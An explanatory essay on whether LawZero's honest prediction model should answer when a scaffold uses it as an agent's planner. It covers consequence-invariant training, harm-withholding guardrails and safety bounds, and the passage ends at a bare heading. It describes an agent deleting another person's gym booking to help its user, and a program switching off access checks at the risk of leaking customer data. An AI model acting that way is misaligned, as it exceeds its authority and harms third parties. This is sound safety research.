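# How a prediction model should respond when asked to serve as an agent's planner

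## How a prediction model becomes part of an agent

A prediction model, or predictor, is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. A user gives it a statement and some background, and it returns a probability between 0 and 1. The statement might be that it will rain in Lyon tomorrow, or that a server will come back up if an engineer restarts it. Such models interest AI safety researchers because a model that only estimates what is true could contain a great deal of knowledge without pursuing any goal of its own.

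People use estimates to decide what to do, and programs can do the same. A short program can ask the model to estimate the outcome of each available action, take the action with the best estimate, record the result and repeat. The model still only predicts, but together the program and the model pursue a goal. Researchers disagree about how the model should respond when a program uses it this way.

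### The parts

The Scientist AI is a design for a pure predictor from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes the aim as an AI without agency, memory or state that assigns probabilities to statements, given other statements. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the model Q. Given a context x and a statement y, the model returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. They call Q honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kind of model it is, and never on what an answer would bring about. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. Q is also stateless, which means it keeps no memory between queries.

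An interventional query, written P(goal | do(action)), is about how likely a goal is if someone takes an action. An example is "How likely is the database to be running by morning if someone restarts the server?" The "do" means that someone intervenes to take the action, which differs from merely learning that it happened. Engineers mostly restart servers that already have problems, so learning of a restart is evidence that something was wrong. The interventional query excludes that evidence and includes only the effect of the restart itself.

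A scaffold, also called a harness, is any structure that calls the model as a subroutine. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, describes scaffolding as code built around a language model to extend what it can do, usually without altering the model's internals. The scaffold writes the queries, uses the answers, runs tools and keeps the memory. In Voyager, a scaffold for the game Minecraft, the language model GPT-4 interacted with the game only through the surrounding code, which gave it the state of the game as text and let its output control the game through an interface.

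*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. The planner is the part of an agent that proposes or ranks the next actions. "System" means the model and its scaffold together, and a system can be an agent when the model alone is not.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: affordances, which are the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. An ordinary classifier that learns to fit its data has no preference, but it gains a small one if its designers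 put double weight on one class. On this account, a model of human text has no goals merely by being a model of text, but a scaffold can easily give it some.

A scaffold can make a prediction model part of an agent in two ways. The first is to have the model continue a text in which somebody is pursuing a goal. Because people wrote the training text, the continuation will often imitate a person pursuing that goal. The second is to rank probabilities instead of relying on imitation. This second method is the relevant one for Q, because Q returns probabilities.

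That route works because planning is close to prediction. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best. If they are right, a good predictor already has most of what a planner needs. Ordinary code can supply the rest, which is a goal, a list of things to try, a means of acting and a record of what has happened so far.

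### The loop

The procedure runs as follows.

1. An operator writes down a goal, and the scaffold stores it.
2. The scaffold lists candidate actions. They may come from a fixed menu or from a second model that generates suggestions. Q only scores statements, so something else has to propose them.
3. For each candidate the scaffold sends Q a query. The context holds everything recorded so far, and the statement is that the goal comes about if someone takes this action.
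4. The scaffold compares the numbers and carries out the action with the highest one, using whatever tools it has.
5. It records the action and the result, adds both to the context, and returns to step 2 until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

Let h be the history so far. The scaffold picks the action a that maximizes Q(goal | h, do(a)), observes a result o, and adds the pair (a, o) to h. The goal (a stored sentence), the memory (h), and the choice (made by the line of code that picks the largest number) are all outside Q.

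### A database to restore by morning

Take an invented case. A company's customer database has gone down overnight, and an operator has given a maintenance program one instruction: have it running by morning. The program can restart the server, restore a backup, or switch off the access checks, which have been refusing the database's own connections. Q's estimates are these:

| Action | Database runs by morning | Customer data leaks |
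|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Restore a backup | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Switch off access checks | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Suppose all six numbers are as good as the evidence allows. The program sends three queries, all about the middle column, because its goal covers nothing else. It compares 0.55, 0.80 and 0.93 and switches off the access checks. Customer data then has a 0.60 probability of leaking, although every answer was honest and nobody wanted a leak. One more query would have returned that figure, but the program had no instruction to send it.

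A slightly different program would have acted differently on the same estimates. Let it score each action by the chance of success minus w times the chance of a leak, where w says how bad a leak is compared with a database that is still down in the morning. Restoring the backup scores 0.80 − 0.03w, and switching off the checks scores 0.93 − 0.60w. The backup wins as soon as w exceeds 0.13/0.57, or about 0.23. So an operator who minds a leak even a quarter as much as a missed deadline should prefer the backup. (Restarting the server comes out on top only once w passes 25.)

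A saboteur who wants the database to stay down can change the goal stored in the original program to "still down in the morning". Q's estimates for that outcome under the three repairs are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.07, so the program chooses the first, restarting the server, which is the repair least likely to work. The model is the same in both runs. In the terms that Fornasiere and colleagues use, the preference between outcomes belongs to the scaffold.

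The second turn of the loop shows that Q's statelessness makes little difference. Suppose the access checks are turned off and the database still fails to start, which had a 7 per cent chance of happening. The program records this, and its next queries begin by stating that the checks have been off since 01:40, the database is still down and five hours remain. Each query on its own looks like one an engineer might type. Q has no record of the earlier queries, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next, but the system can, because the program supplies the record each time.

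### How current software does it

Engineers now routinely build loops of this kind. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots) as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses. An agent puts such a model inside a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Foster distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from a process, which executes a program.

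For Foster, an agent built on a foundation model is new because it works out its steps at run time from the goal, its observations and its memory. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, also runs unattended, but a developer wrote its corrective steps in advance. With a fixed menu of three repairs, the database program falls somewhere between the two. Once a second model writes the menu, the program is an agent in Foster's full sense, limited only by its tools, permissions and computing budget.

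Larger scaffolds divide the work into roles. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes a research assistant used at Argonne National Laboratory for combustion science, materials research and energy process safety. A router receives each request first. It answers simple requests itself, passes those that need a single lookup or tool to a coordinator, and sends those that need several steps to a planner. The planner splits the task into parts and delegates them, sometimes to further planners, up to a fixed depth. An evaluator's feedback on earlier steps can influence where the router sends the work next.

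Planners in AISAC never run tools. Only helpers do, and each helper can use only the tools in its configuration. This separation is meant to control side effects and leave a clear record, and it probably helps with both. It also means that a component can direct nearly everything a system does without being able to act directly. Q would be in much the same position inside the database program, where it would only answer questions but its answers could determine much of what the program does.

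Replacing the model behind a role takes very little work. In AISAC, a configuration profile ties each agent to a particular language model and prompt, and one agent can have several profiles. In RPent, a program that controls robots with language models, a single command-line flag selects one of three planners, and another setting specifies the model. RPent's manual page, *Agentic planner*, includes Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 among its examples. All three planners receive the same prompts and tool descriptions, so a new planner requires no change to the tools.

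RPent also lets users write their own planner. The planner must take in the prompts, extract the tool calls from the model's replies and pass them on, return each result to the model, and stop when the task is finished or it reaches a cap on rounds of tool calls. The default cap is 100 rounds, and a single task from LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, rarely needs more than about 30.

These programs need a model that writes out its next tool call, but Q returns only probabilities. Using Q would therefore require an adapter. Another model would suggest a handful of tool calls, Q would score them, and the adapter would forward the one with the highest score. This is compatible with RPent's four duties. The scaffold can also be simple, since AISafety.info judges that a simple one captures most of the value for most applications.

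Everything so far looks one action ahead. Chess programs look further by searching a tree of moves and replies, which Bengio and colleagues give as their example of explicit planning, in contrast to a neural network that has learned to propose a good move at once. Chess has exact rules for what each move leads to. A database outage has none, but a predictor can stand in for them as a simulator. The program queries Q about which situations might follow each action and how likely each is, then repeats the exercise from each of those situations. The value V of a situation s is

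V(s) = max over a of Σ Q(s′ | s, do(a)) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and V is 1 if the goal is met and 0 if time has run out. With three actions and two possible results for each, looking four actions ahead gives 6⁴ = 1,296 end points. That is tedious for a person and quick for a machine. None of the queries has to mention a plan, because the plan exists only in the program's tree. Errors in the estimates multiply along each branch, which is a good reason for the program to take one real action, see what happens and search again.

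### Where the question comes from

People hoped for a machine that would give answers without taking actions before any of this software existed. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and they reviewed the methods for controlling it.

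The same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI, using Google Maps as an everyday example. He described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize a chosen quantity. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this encouraging because a programmer can leave out the second step, but anyone who has the tool can also write that step themselves.

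Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that bad actors could turn their proposed non-agentic model, the Scientist AI, into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. Bad actors could do this by asking the model what to do to achieve some goal and continuing to feed it the observations that follow from each action. The paper's example of such a goal is building a dangerous new weapon, and Bengio and colleagues warn that humans could lose control without proper safeguards. The remedies they list are technical guardrails derived from the Scientist AI itself, security measures around its use, and law and regulation. They do not say there whether the model should treat such a query differently from any other.

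One reader who commented on the online announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that if a model is trained to classify chess moves by quality, labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" is enough to make it an agent. The reader concluded that the paper draws too sharp a line between agentic and non-agentic systems and overstates how much safety that distinction provides. The reader and the paper agree that a predictor is easy to convert into an agent, but whether a predictor in a loop is as dangerous as an agent that got its goals from training is a separate dispute.

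In their 2026 paper on Q, Bengio and colleagues argue that, under stated conditions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They add that people could still use the predictor inside an agentic system, and their argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds or deliberate misuse. The database operator meant no harm but wrote a careless goal, and such cases may well be more common than deliberate misuse.

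When the query about the access checks arrives, there are five things that could happen.

1. Q answers as usual, with 0.93, and the people who write and run the program are responsible for its goal and its limits.
2. A guardrail, which is a check that estimates the harm an answer or action would cause, withholds the answer because a leak is too likely.
3. Q forecasts what is likely to happen, leaks included, but supplies no plan or recommended action.
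4. Q recognises that a program is using it as a planner and declines to answer.
5. The provider leaves Q's answers as they are and restricts who may query it and for what purposes.

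## The case for answering and leaving goals to the surrounding program

If Q answers, it gives the maintenance program the same 0.93 for switching off the access checks that it would give a curious engineer who typed the same query. The case for answering this way comes from LawZero's 2026 papers. A model that adjusted its answers to the asker's plans would no longer be honest in LawZero's sense, because its answers would depend on their possible consequences. Something may still have to refuse dangerous queries, but LawZero assigns that job to other software.

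### Separating facts from what people say

People write text for purposes such as persuading or selling, and a language model that learns to continue that text picks up those purposes along with the facts. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which turns every piece of training text into one of two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The dataset records only that he wrote this, which is true even though his claim is false.

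The model treats the truth of the claim itself as a latent variable, an unknown it has to estimate. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to repeat it. A model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who write such pages, and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape. Users put their queries in the factual form, so they get an estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

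The maintenance program's queries may include the operator's instruction to have the database running by morning. Under LawZero's design, Q receives the instruction as a record that an operator wrote those words. The record is evidence about the operator, and Q's training never teaches it to obey text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same reasoning to a common trick for breaking chatbots, which is to tell them to ignore their earlier instructions. Q would receive that text, too, as a record of what somebody wrote.

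### One target, and no reward for results

Training aims Q at a single target, a Bayesian posterior. It begins with a prior P₀, which spreads probability over causal accounts of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior Pₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training objective J measures how far Q is from the posterior Pₙ, and it reaches zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every query. Pₙ can be wrong where data are scarce, and Q only approximates it because nobody can compute Pₙ exactly. But J includes nothing else, such as user approval, that training could improve by making Q less accurate.

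The other restriction is consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on Q, forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether developers observe, predict or only hope for those effects. The rule also applies to choosing which saved version to keep, so developers may not release two versions and keep the one that leads to fewer accidents. They may, however, record the accidents and add them to a later model's dataset as ordinary evidence.

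LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then throws the game. Training that scored a predictor on how events turned out after its forecasts would likewise reward it for making those forecasts come true. Q may still forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but the rule forbids choosing Q because it caused those consequences.

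A formal version of this argument uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the relabelled query the same answer as the original. In one worked example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and Q's published forecasts influence the direction. Since up and down are interchangeable in the prior, any upward push at +5 must come with an equal downward push at −5. Q therefore cannot steer the number towards +10 from every position on the line, but it could still steer it towards zero, which swapping up and down leaves unchanged. How much protection this gives outside toy examples depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues leave that question open.

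### Where the goals go

Because Q has no goals, any goals the system needs must be in the scaffold. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, as when engineers put a model in a loop that keeps acting until a task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. People can find the maintenance program's goal by reading its code, whereas a drive that a network acquired during training might not show up anywhere they can inspect.

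Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply this division to a software patch. The scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes the patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. A deployment layer then compares the estimates with thresholds that people set in advance. Bengio and colleagues require every such selection step outside Q to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as calibration scores, fixed test suites or estimates of harm.

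Under this division, the system could also remain commercially competitive with agents. It would probably need to search, run experiments and use tools, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it can do all of this as long as the scaffold orchestrates the work and Q receives the results only as context. Training Q itself on how its tool calls turned out would bring back the pressure that the design is supposed to remove.

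### The argument in four premises

Bengio and colleagues do not lay out an argument about how Q should treat a planner, but one follows fairly directly from their definitions.

1. People can rely on Q because nothing that follows from an answer influences the answer.
2. If Q answered differently because of what the asker was going to do, something that follows from the answer would be influencing it.
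3. A planner and a curious engineer can send the same query, and then only the use they make of the answer differs.
4. A layer outside Q can do any refusing that needs doing.

So Q should give both askers the same number, and the scaffold around it should handle refusals. In LawZero's own example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Q computes its estimate of 55 per cent, and the scaffold withholds it.

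**Premise 1** is stronger than it needs to be. A predictor that withheld one class of answers would not thereby have a goal of its own, any more than a librarian becomes a schemer by declining to look up a bomb recipe. The better reason for strictness is that to train Q to withhold answers, developers would have to reward it for the effects of its answers. They could then no longer argue that training does not push Q towards one outcome over another.

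Refusing or altering predictions can also weaken guardrails. Suppose a thief runs the maintenance program with the goal "customer data leaks". To rank the repair that switches off the access checks, the program queries Q for the probability of a leak if someone makes that repair. A guardrail meant to prevent leaks has to send the same query, and both need the answer 0.60. If Q refuses the thief based only on the query, it must also refuse the guardrail, and if Q lowers the number, the guardrail may approve the repair.

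**Premise 2** looks almost true by definition, because LawZero says a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. A model that forecasts what the asker will do and changes its answer to avoid that outcome clearly qualifies. A model that follows a fixed rule about wording is a harder case, and most of the disagreement is about such models.

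Premise 3 holds only if both the statement and the context are the same. Suppose the context shows that a program will carry out whichever action scores highest, and Q is asked whether the server will restart tonight. Q should use that information, because it is evidence about whether the server will restart. Q's published answer may even determine the outcome, since a high estimate could trigger the restart. Several different answers might then each come true if published. In LawZero's design, Q estimates what would happen under each possible answer, and an audited rule in the scaffold chooses among the self-consistent answers. The incentives that arise when forecasts decide actions are a problem for training. Most of a planner's queries avoid the difficulty of multiple self-consistent answers because they are already conditional on a particular action.

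**Premise 4** treats two programs as one, though they may have different owners. The customer's maintenance program holds the goal. The provider's deployment layer sits between that program and Q and can withhold an answer. LawZero can audit its own layer but not a loop that a stranger writes at home. That is tolerable while every query passes through the provider's layer, but someone who copies the model's weights can run it without that layer. Training Q to refuse would probably not help much then either, because whoever has the weights can retrain it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that someone will have to restrict and regulate access.

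They are optimistic about a public interface, though, and think two limits might be enough: users may query only in the factual form, and they may not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The maintenance program would meet both limits, because its queries are already factual in form and concern servers. Only the filter that Fornasiere and colleagues add could then keep the program from receiving the 0.93. In that filter, another instance of the system estimates how much harm an answer is likely to do.

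Readable goals may also offer less protection than people expect. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian news story about a man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. It could not restore the booking. The man's goal was visible throughout and innocent. An auditor reading "have the database running by morning" might well approve that goal too.

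The goal also may not stay in readable code. In a larger system, a second model proposes the actions, and Bengio and colleagues allow that model to be an untrusted agent. Their audit rule covers how the scaffold selects among proposals, but not why the second model proposed those actions and left out others, so the design relies on Q's estimates to detect a bad set of proposals.

### A fixed rule about wording

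Suppose developers add a simple rule that the model returns nothing whenever someone asks how likely a goal is if a person takes a certain action. The rule blocks the query about the access checks, but it also blocks a gardener who asks whether watering the tomatoes will save them. Applying the rule at run time involves no forecast of what the asker will do, so it is unclear whether the rule counts as sensitivity to consequences.

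A fixed rule for handling action queries does not seem to count as a goal under LawZero's thin definition, because the output depends on the text of the query and would be the same whatever happened next. A rule that treats all action queries alike should also pass the formal test, since a predictor that gave the same answer to every query would pass. A rule that blocked queries about leaks and allowed queries about repairs would treat outcomes unequally, but the formal test would probably miss this. It detects unequal treatment only where two outcomes can be swapped by relabelling without changing the prior, and leaks and repairs can hardly be swapped that way. The people who wrote the rule were certainly thinking about consequences, but so were the people who set the guardrail's threshold.

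Premise 2 therefore does not exclude a fixed rule. The objection to putting one inside Q needs a different basis, and there are two good candidates.

The more basic reason to answer is honesty. In the 2026 paper, Q always outputs a number strictly between 0 and 1, and only the deployment layer has a symbol for giving no answer. Training Q to withhold answers would mean either changing it so that it no longer always outputs such a number, or training it to report a number that differs from its estimate. The second option moves Q away from Pₙ and so raises J, even if only wording triggers the misreporting.

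A fixed rule also gains nothing from being inside a neural network. A few lines of ordinary code can apply it before the query reaches Q, and an auditor can read them. If developers instead train Q on examples that people have labelled as planner or non-planner queries, it is hard to tell whether the network has learned to respond to a query's wording or to guess the asker's purpose. Rewarding Q for refusing because planners might do harm would also base the training signal on predicted consequences, which consequence-invariance explicitly rules out.

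So the argument is a good reason not to train Q to judge its askers. It is a weak objection to a filter outside Q, even a crude one, and LawZero doesn't need to oppose such a filter.

### The safety bound

LawZero's case for trusting Q rests on a theorem about what training is likely to produce. Designers name a harmful event H. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from a 1 per cent chance to a 2 per cent chance adds about 0.7.) The probabilities come from the honest posterior Pₙ, so the definition measures danger only as far as the data reveal it.

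The theorem of Bengio and colleagues is that at every step t of training

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms are defined by grouping all the predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands of nearly equal loss J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within any band. As a hypothetical example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability of ending up with one is at most one in a million.

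The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider a mental health chatbot with Q as its guardrail. Gravely harming 100 users might require Q to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, independently of the others, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

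That number is not reassuring by itself, because errors in neural networks are often related. One shared weakness, such as underrating slow emotional influence, could produce all 10,000 together. Bengio and colleagues describe the figure as illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. They also acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Their partial remedy is to give queries about harm real weight in training, so that a weakness of this kind would raise J.

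They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlation. This is plausible but hard to check, since neither number can be computed directly in practice. Randomly initialised networks almost never reach the low loss of a trained one, so researchers cannot estimate R_shell in the bands that matter just by drawing networks and counting. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

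The full safety case assumes that

- the prior is neutral, and nobody has chosen the data in order to steer the posterior;
- the honest posterior is the only minimum of the training objective;
- no training signal depends on the consequences of answers;
- training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by more than C_bad, and never reaches predictors that initialisation could not have produced;
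- dangerous predictors are rare in every band to begin with;
- choices in the scaffold follow explicit, audited criteria;
- withholding an answer is the cautious thing to do;
- the honest posterior, deployed behind its guardrail, stays within A_safe over the whole course of its use.

The last assumption matters most when planners are asking, because a planner's loop produces many releases. Let H be a leak of customer data, and suppose that thousands of programs like the maintenance program use Q. Unless the guardrail stops them, honest answers will make leaks more likely. If the increase exceeds A_safe, then Pₙ itself would count as dangerous, and so would nearly every predictor close enough to it. R_shell would be near one, and the bound would exclude nothing, even though training had gone as planned. Bengio and colleagues note that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a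 large effect, and that designers must check or assume that they do not.

### Harms outside the bound

The theorem concerns predictors that turn out to be dangerous because of hidden goals or coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, agentic scaffolds, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, lists the same three exclusions and describes agentic extensions as current research.

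The database outage could go wrong in each of the three ways. The saboteur who wants the database to stay down is misusing Q. If Q had few records of servers like this one and estimated the chance of a leak at 0.06 instead of 0.60, that would be an honest mistake. Given that estimate, even a planner that queried it about leaks would switch off the access checks. The well-meaning operator with a careless goal has built an unsafe scaffold around a predictor that works properly.

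LawZero has a reasoned but unproven case that developers should not train Q to adjust its answers according to who is asking or why. The claim that the surrounding program can hold the goals safely still needs its own safety case, which Bengio and colleagues list as future work.

### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler proposed a related division of roles in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). An open agency works more like a human organisation than a single agent. Some models generate competing plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose among the results. Further systems then carry out limited tasks while others monitor progress, and the plans change in response. Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as one agent that holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out.

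In both proposals, the component that has the knowledge does not have the power to choose. To make the system trustworthy, LawZero wants one component so neutral that the rest of the system can rely on it. Drexler depends more on having several components with different jobs, so that a bad plan must pass review by components that had no part in writing it.

The maintenance program shows why the extra roles are worth having. A critic assigned to look for side effects would have asked about leaks, and a person choosing between 0.93 with a probable leak and 0.80 without one would most likely have restored the backup. Q could supply figures to both the planner and the critic without distinguishing between them. The weak point is relying on a person to choose, which takes time, and at two in the morning an operator may prefer to let the program pick the largest number. The critics also add little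 if they miss the same things as the planners.

### How far LawZero has got

By late November 2026 LawZero had money, computing power and a detailed specification, but it had not announced a trained Q. Its research page set out its aims and listed papers, one of which reported an experiment where existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI.

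Important parts of the design still lack a finished method. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. The treatment of self-fulfilling forecasts depends on Q correctly estimating what would happen if it gave a different answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe how to ensure this as an open problem. LawZero also intends to train Q from scratch on specially prepared data, which needs a great deal of computing, rather than start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

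Some of that is on its way. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026) for an office in Berlin and a partnership on computing capacity under Canadian control (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero had started in June 2025 with 40 million dollars from philanthropists.

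According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In that role, nearly all of its queries will come from programs and will be about what happens if an agent takes some action.

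## The case for withholding answers predicted to cause harm

Bengio describes a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and rejects the action if so. The same check works on Q's answers if releasing an answer counts as an action. Q then estimates everything honestly, and the scaffold withholds only the numbers that would cause harm if released. In the database case, Q still computes 0.93 for switching off the access checks, but the scaffold doesn't pass that number to the maintenance program.

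### How the rule works

The scaffold goes through four steps before it answers a query.

1. Q computes q, its answer to the query.
2. The scaffold asks Q how likely a named harm H is if the scaffold releases q.
3. It asks Q how likely H is if it returns "noprediction" instead.
4. It converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts. If the difference reaches a threshold α, the user gets "noprediction". Otherwise the user gets q.

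In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, slightly simplified, the difference is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release noprediction)),

and the scaffold withholds q whenever Δ ≥ α. Here "logit" stands for the log-odds of a probability, and c is whatever context the scaffold has about the query and the user.

In LawZero's toxin example, Q estimates a 55 per cent chance that the chemistry in the user's steps, X, Y and Z, will work. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will cause a harm on the designers' list, which depends on what people would do with the answer. LawZero calls this risk much too high, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

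LawZero's example omits the chance of harm if the scaffold gives no answer, which the rule also requires. If that chance were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would add 3.75 to the log-odds of harm. If it were 29 per cent, perhaps because the user has made the toxin before and hardly needs advice, releasing the answer would add only 0.05, which would fall below most thresholds. The rule limits how much danger an answer adds, however dangerous the situation already is. A designer who wants to prevent anyone, including experts, from getting help with toxins needs an additional rule.

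The formula has no term for whether the user is a person or a program, so that fact matters only as evidence about harm. If the context shows that a program will carry out whichever action scores highest, releasing a number may lead directly to an action, whereas an engineer might see the same number and reconsider. Q could therefore predict more harm from giving 0.93 to the maintenance program than to the engineer, and the scaffold might withhold it only from the program. The gardener who asks whether watering will save the tomatoes gets an answer, and so does an irrigation controller that sends the same query.

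The main advantage of withholding answers predicted to cause harm, compared with banning planning queries, is that it targets predicted harm directly. Most plans are harmless, and many dangerous queries don't involve planning. The approach also leaves Q's training unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrailed predictor is sensitive to consequences, but this sensitivity comes from an explicit rule in the scaffold, so it doesn't conflict with consequence-invariant training.

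### The database case with a guardrail

Let H be a leak of customer data and α be 1, so the scaffold withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of a leak by about 2.7 or more. Suppose the maintenance program skips any action it has no number for, and that it already has the 0.55 for restarting the server.

Next the program requests an estimate for restoring a backup. If the scaffold withholds that estimate, the program will restart the server, with a leak risk of 0.02. If the scaffold releases it, the program will restore the backup, with a leak risk of 0.03. The program then requests an estimate for switching off the access checks. It will switch them off if it receives that estimate and restore the backup if it doesn't.

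| Estimate | Leak risk if withheld | Leak risk if released | Change in log-odds | Result at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a backup: 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.42 | Released |
| Switch off access checks: 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.60 | +3.88 | Withheld |

The program restores the backup. Its goal still doesn't include avoiding leaks. The operator has to accept a lower chance of a working database in exchange for a much lower chance of a leak, but would probably have wanted that.

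The result depends on Q correctly predicting what the program will do both with and without a number. Some search programs try unknown options first. If the maintenance program did that, "noprediction" would lead it to switch off the checks. The leak risk would be 0.60 either way, Δ would be zero, and the scaffold would release the answer because withholding it would prevent nothing.

Withholding an answer also reveals information. If steps X, Y and Z had only a 2 per cent chance of producing the toxin, telling the user so would do little harm, and the scaffold would presumably release the figure. A user who gets "noprediction" can therefore infer that the steps are promising. Designers could prevent this by withholding every answer to such a query, whatever the number, but that would also withhold some harmless answers.

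### Choosing the harm and the threshold

The guardrail only covers harms that its designers have listed. For example, the saboteur wants the database to stay down. Restarting the server is the best way to do that, and its leak risk is only 0.02, so a guardrail against leaks would not withhold the estimates. The designers would also have to list a prolonged outage as a harm.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it to people. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think H can be imperfect here because nobody trains Q to pursue or avoid it. Designers can write H in ordinary language, and if Q considers a dangerous reading of it plausible, that reading raises the estimated risk. This argument is fair for training, but a deployed planner does exert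 some optimisation pressure on H because it keeps trying actions until one is allowed.

The threshold has to allow for errors in Q's own estimates. If Q put the leak risk from switching off the checks at 0.06 instead of 0.60, the increase from 0.03 would be only 0.72 in log-odds, and the scaffold would release the answer. A threshold of 0.5 would have blocked that answer and still released the backup estimate, but nobody could know that in advance. Bengio and colleagues say that designers should choose α conservatively. As future work, they suggest separately estimating how wrong Q might be, so that the threshold could be stricter when Q's estimates are less certain.

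*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of this work, takes a more pessimistic approach to the same uncertainty. It considers many rival theories of the world, one of which, i*, is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time step and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ max over theories i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | i, action)] / (δ × P(i*)),

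where P(i*) is the weight the true theory had before any data came in. The appeal of this bound is that nobody needs to know which theory is true, although somebody does need a lower limit on P(i*).

With δ = 0.05 and P(i*) = 0.1, the formula divides by 0.005. If a theory with only 1 per cent of the weight implies that an action will certainly cause harm, the bound is 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A guardrail that relied on the bound would block nearly everything until the data had all but eliminated such theories. The 2026 rule instead uses Q's overall estimate, in which that theory adds about one percentage point to the risk, so the rule blocks much less but lacks the guarantee.

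### Many small releases

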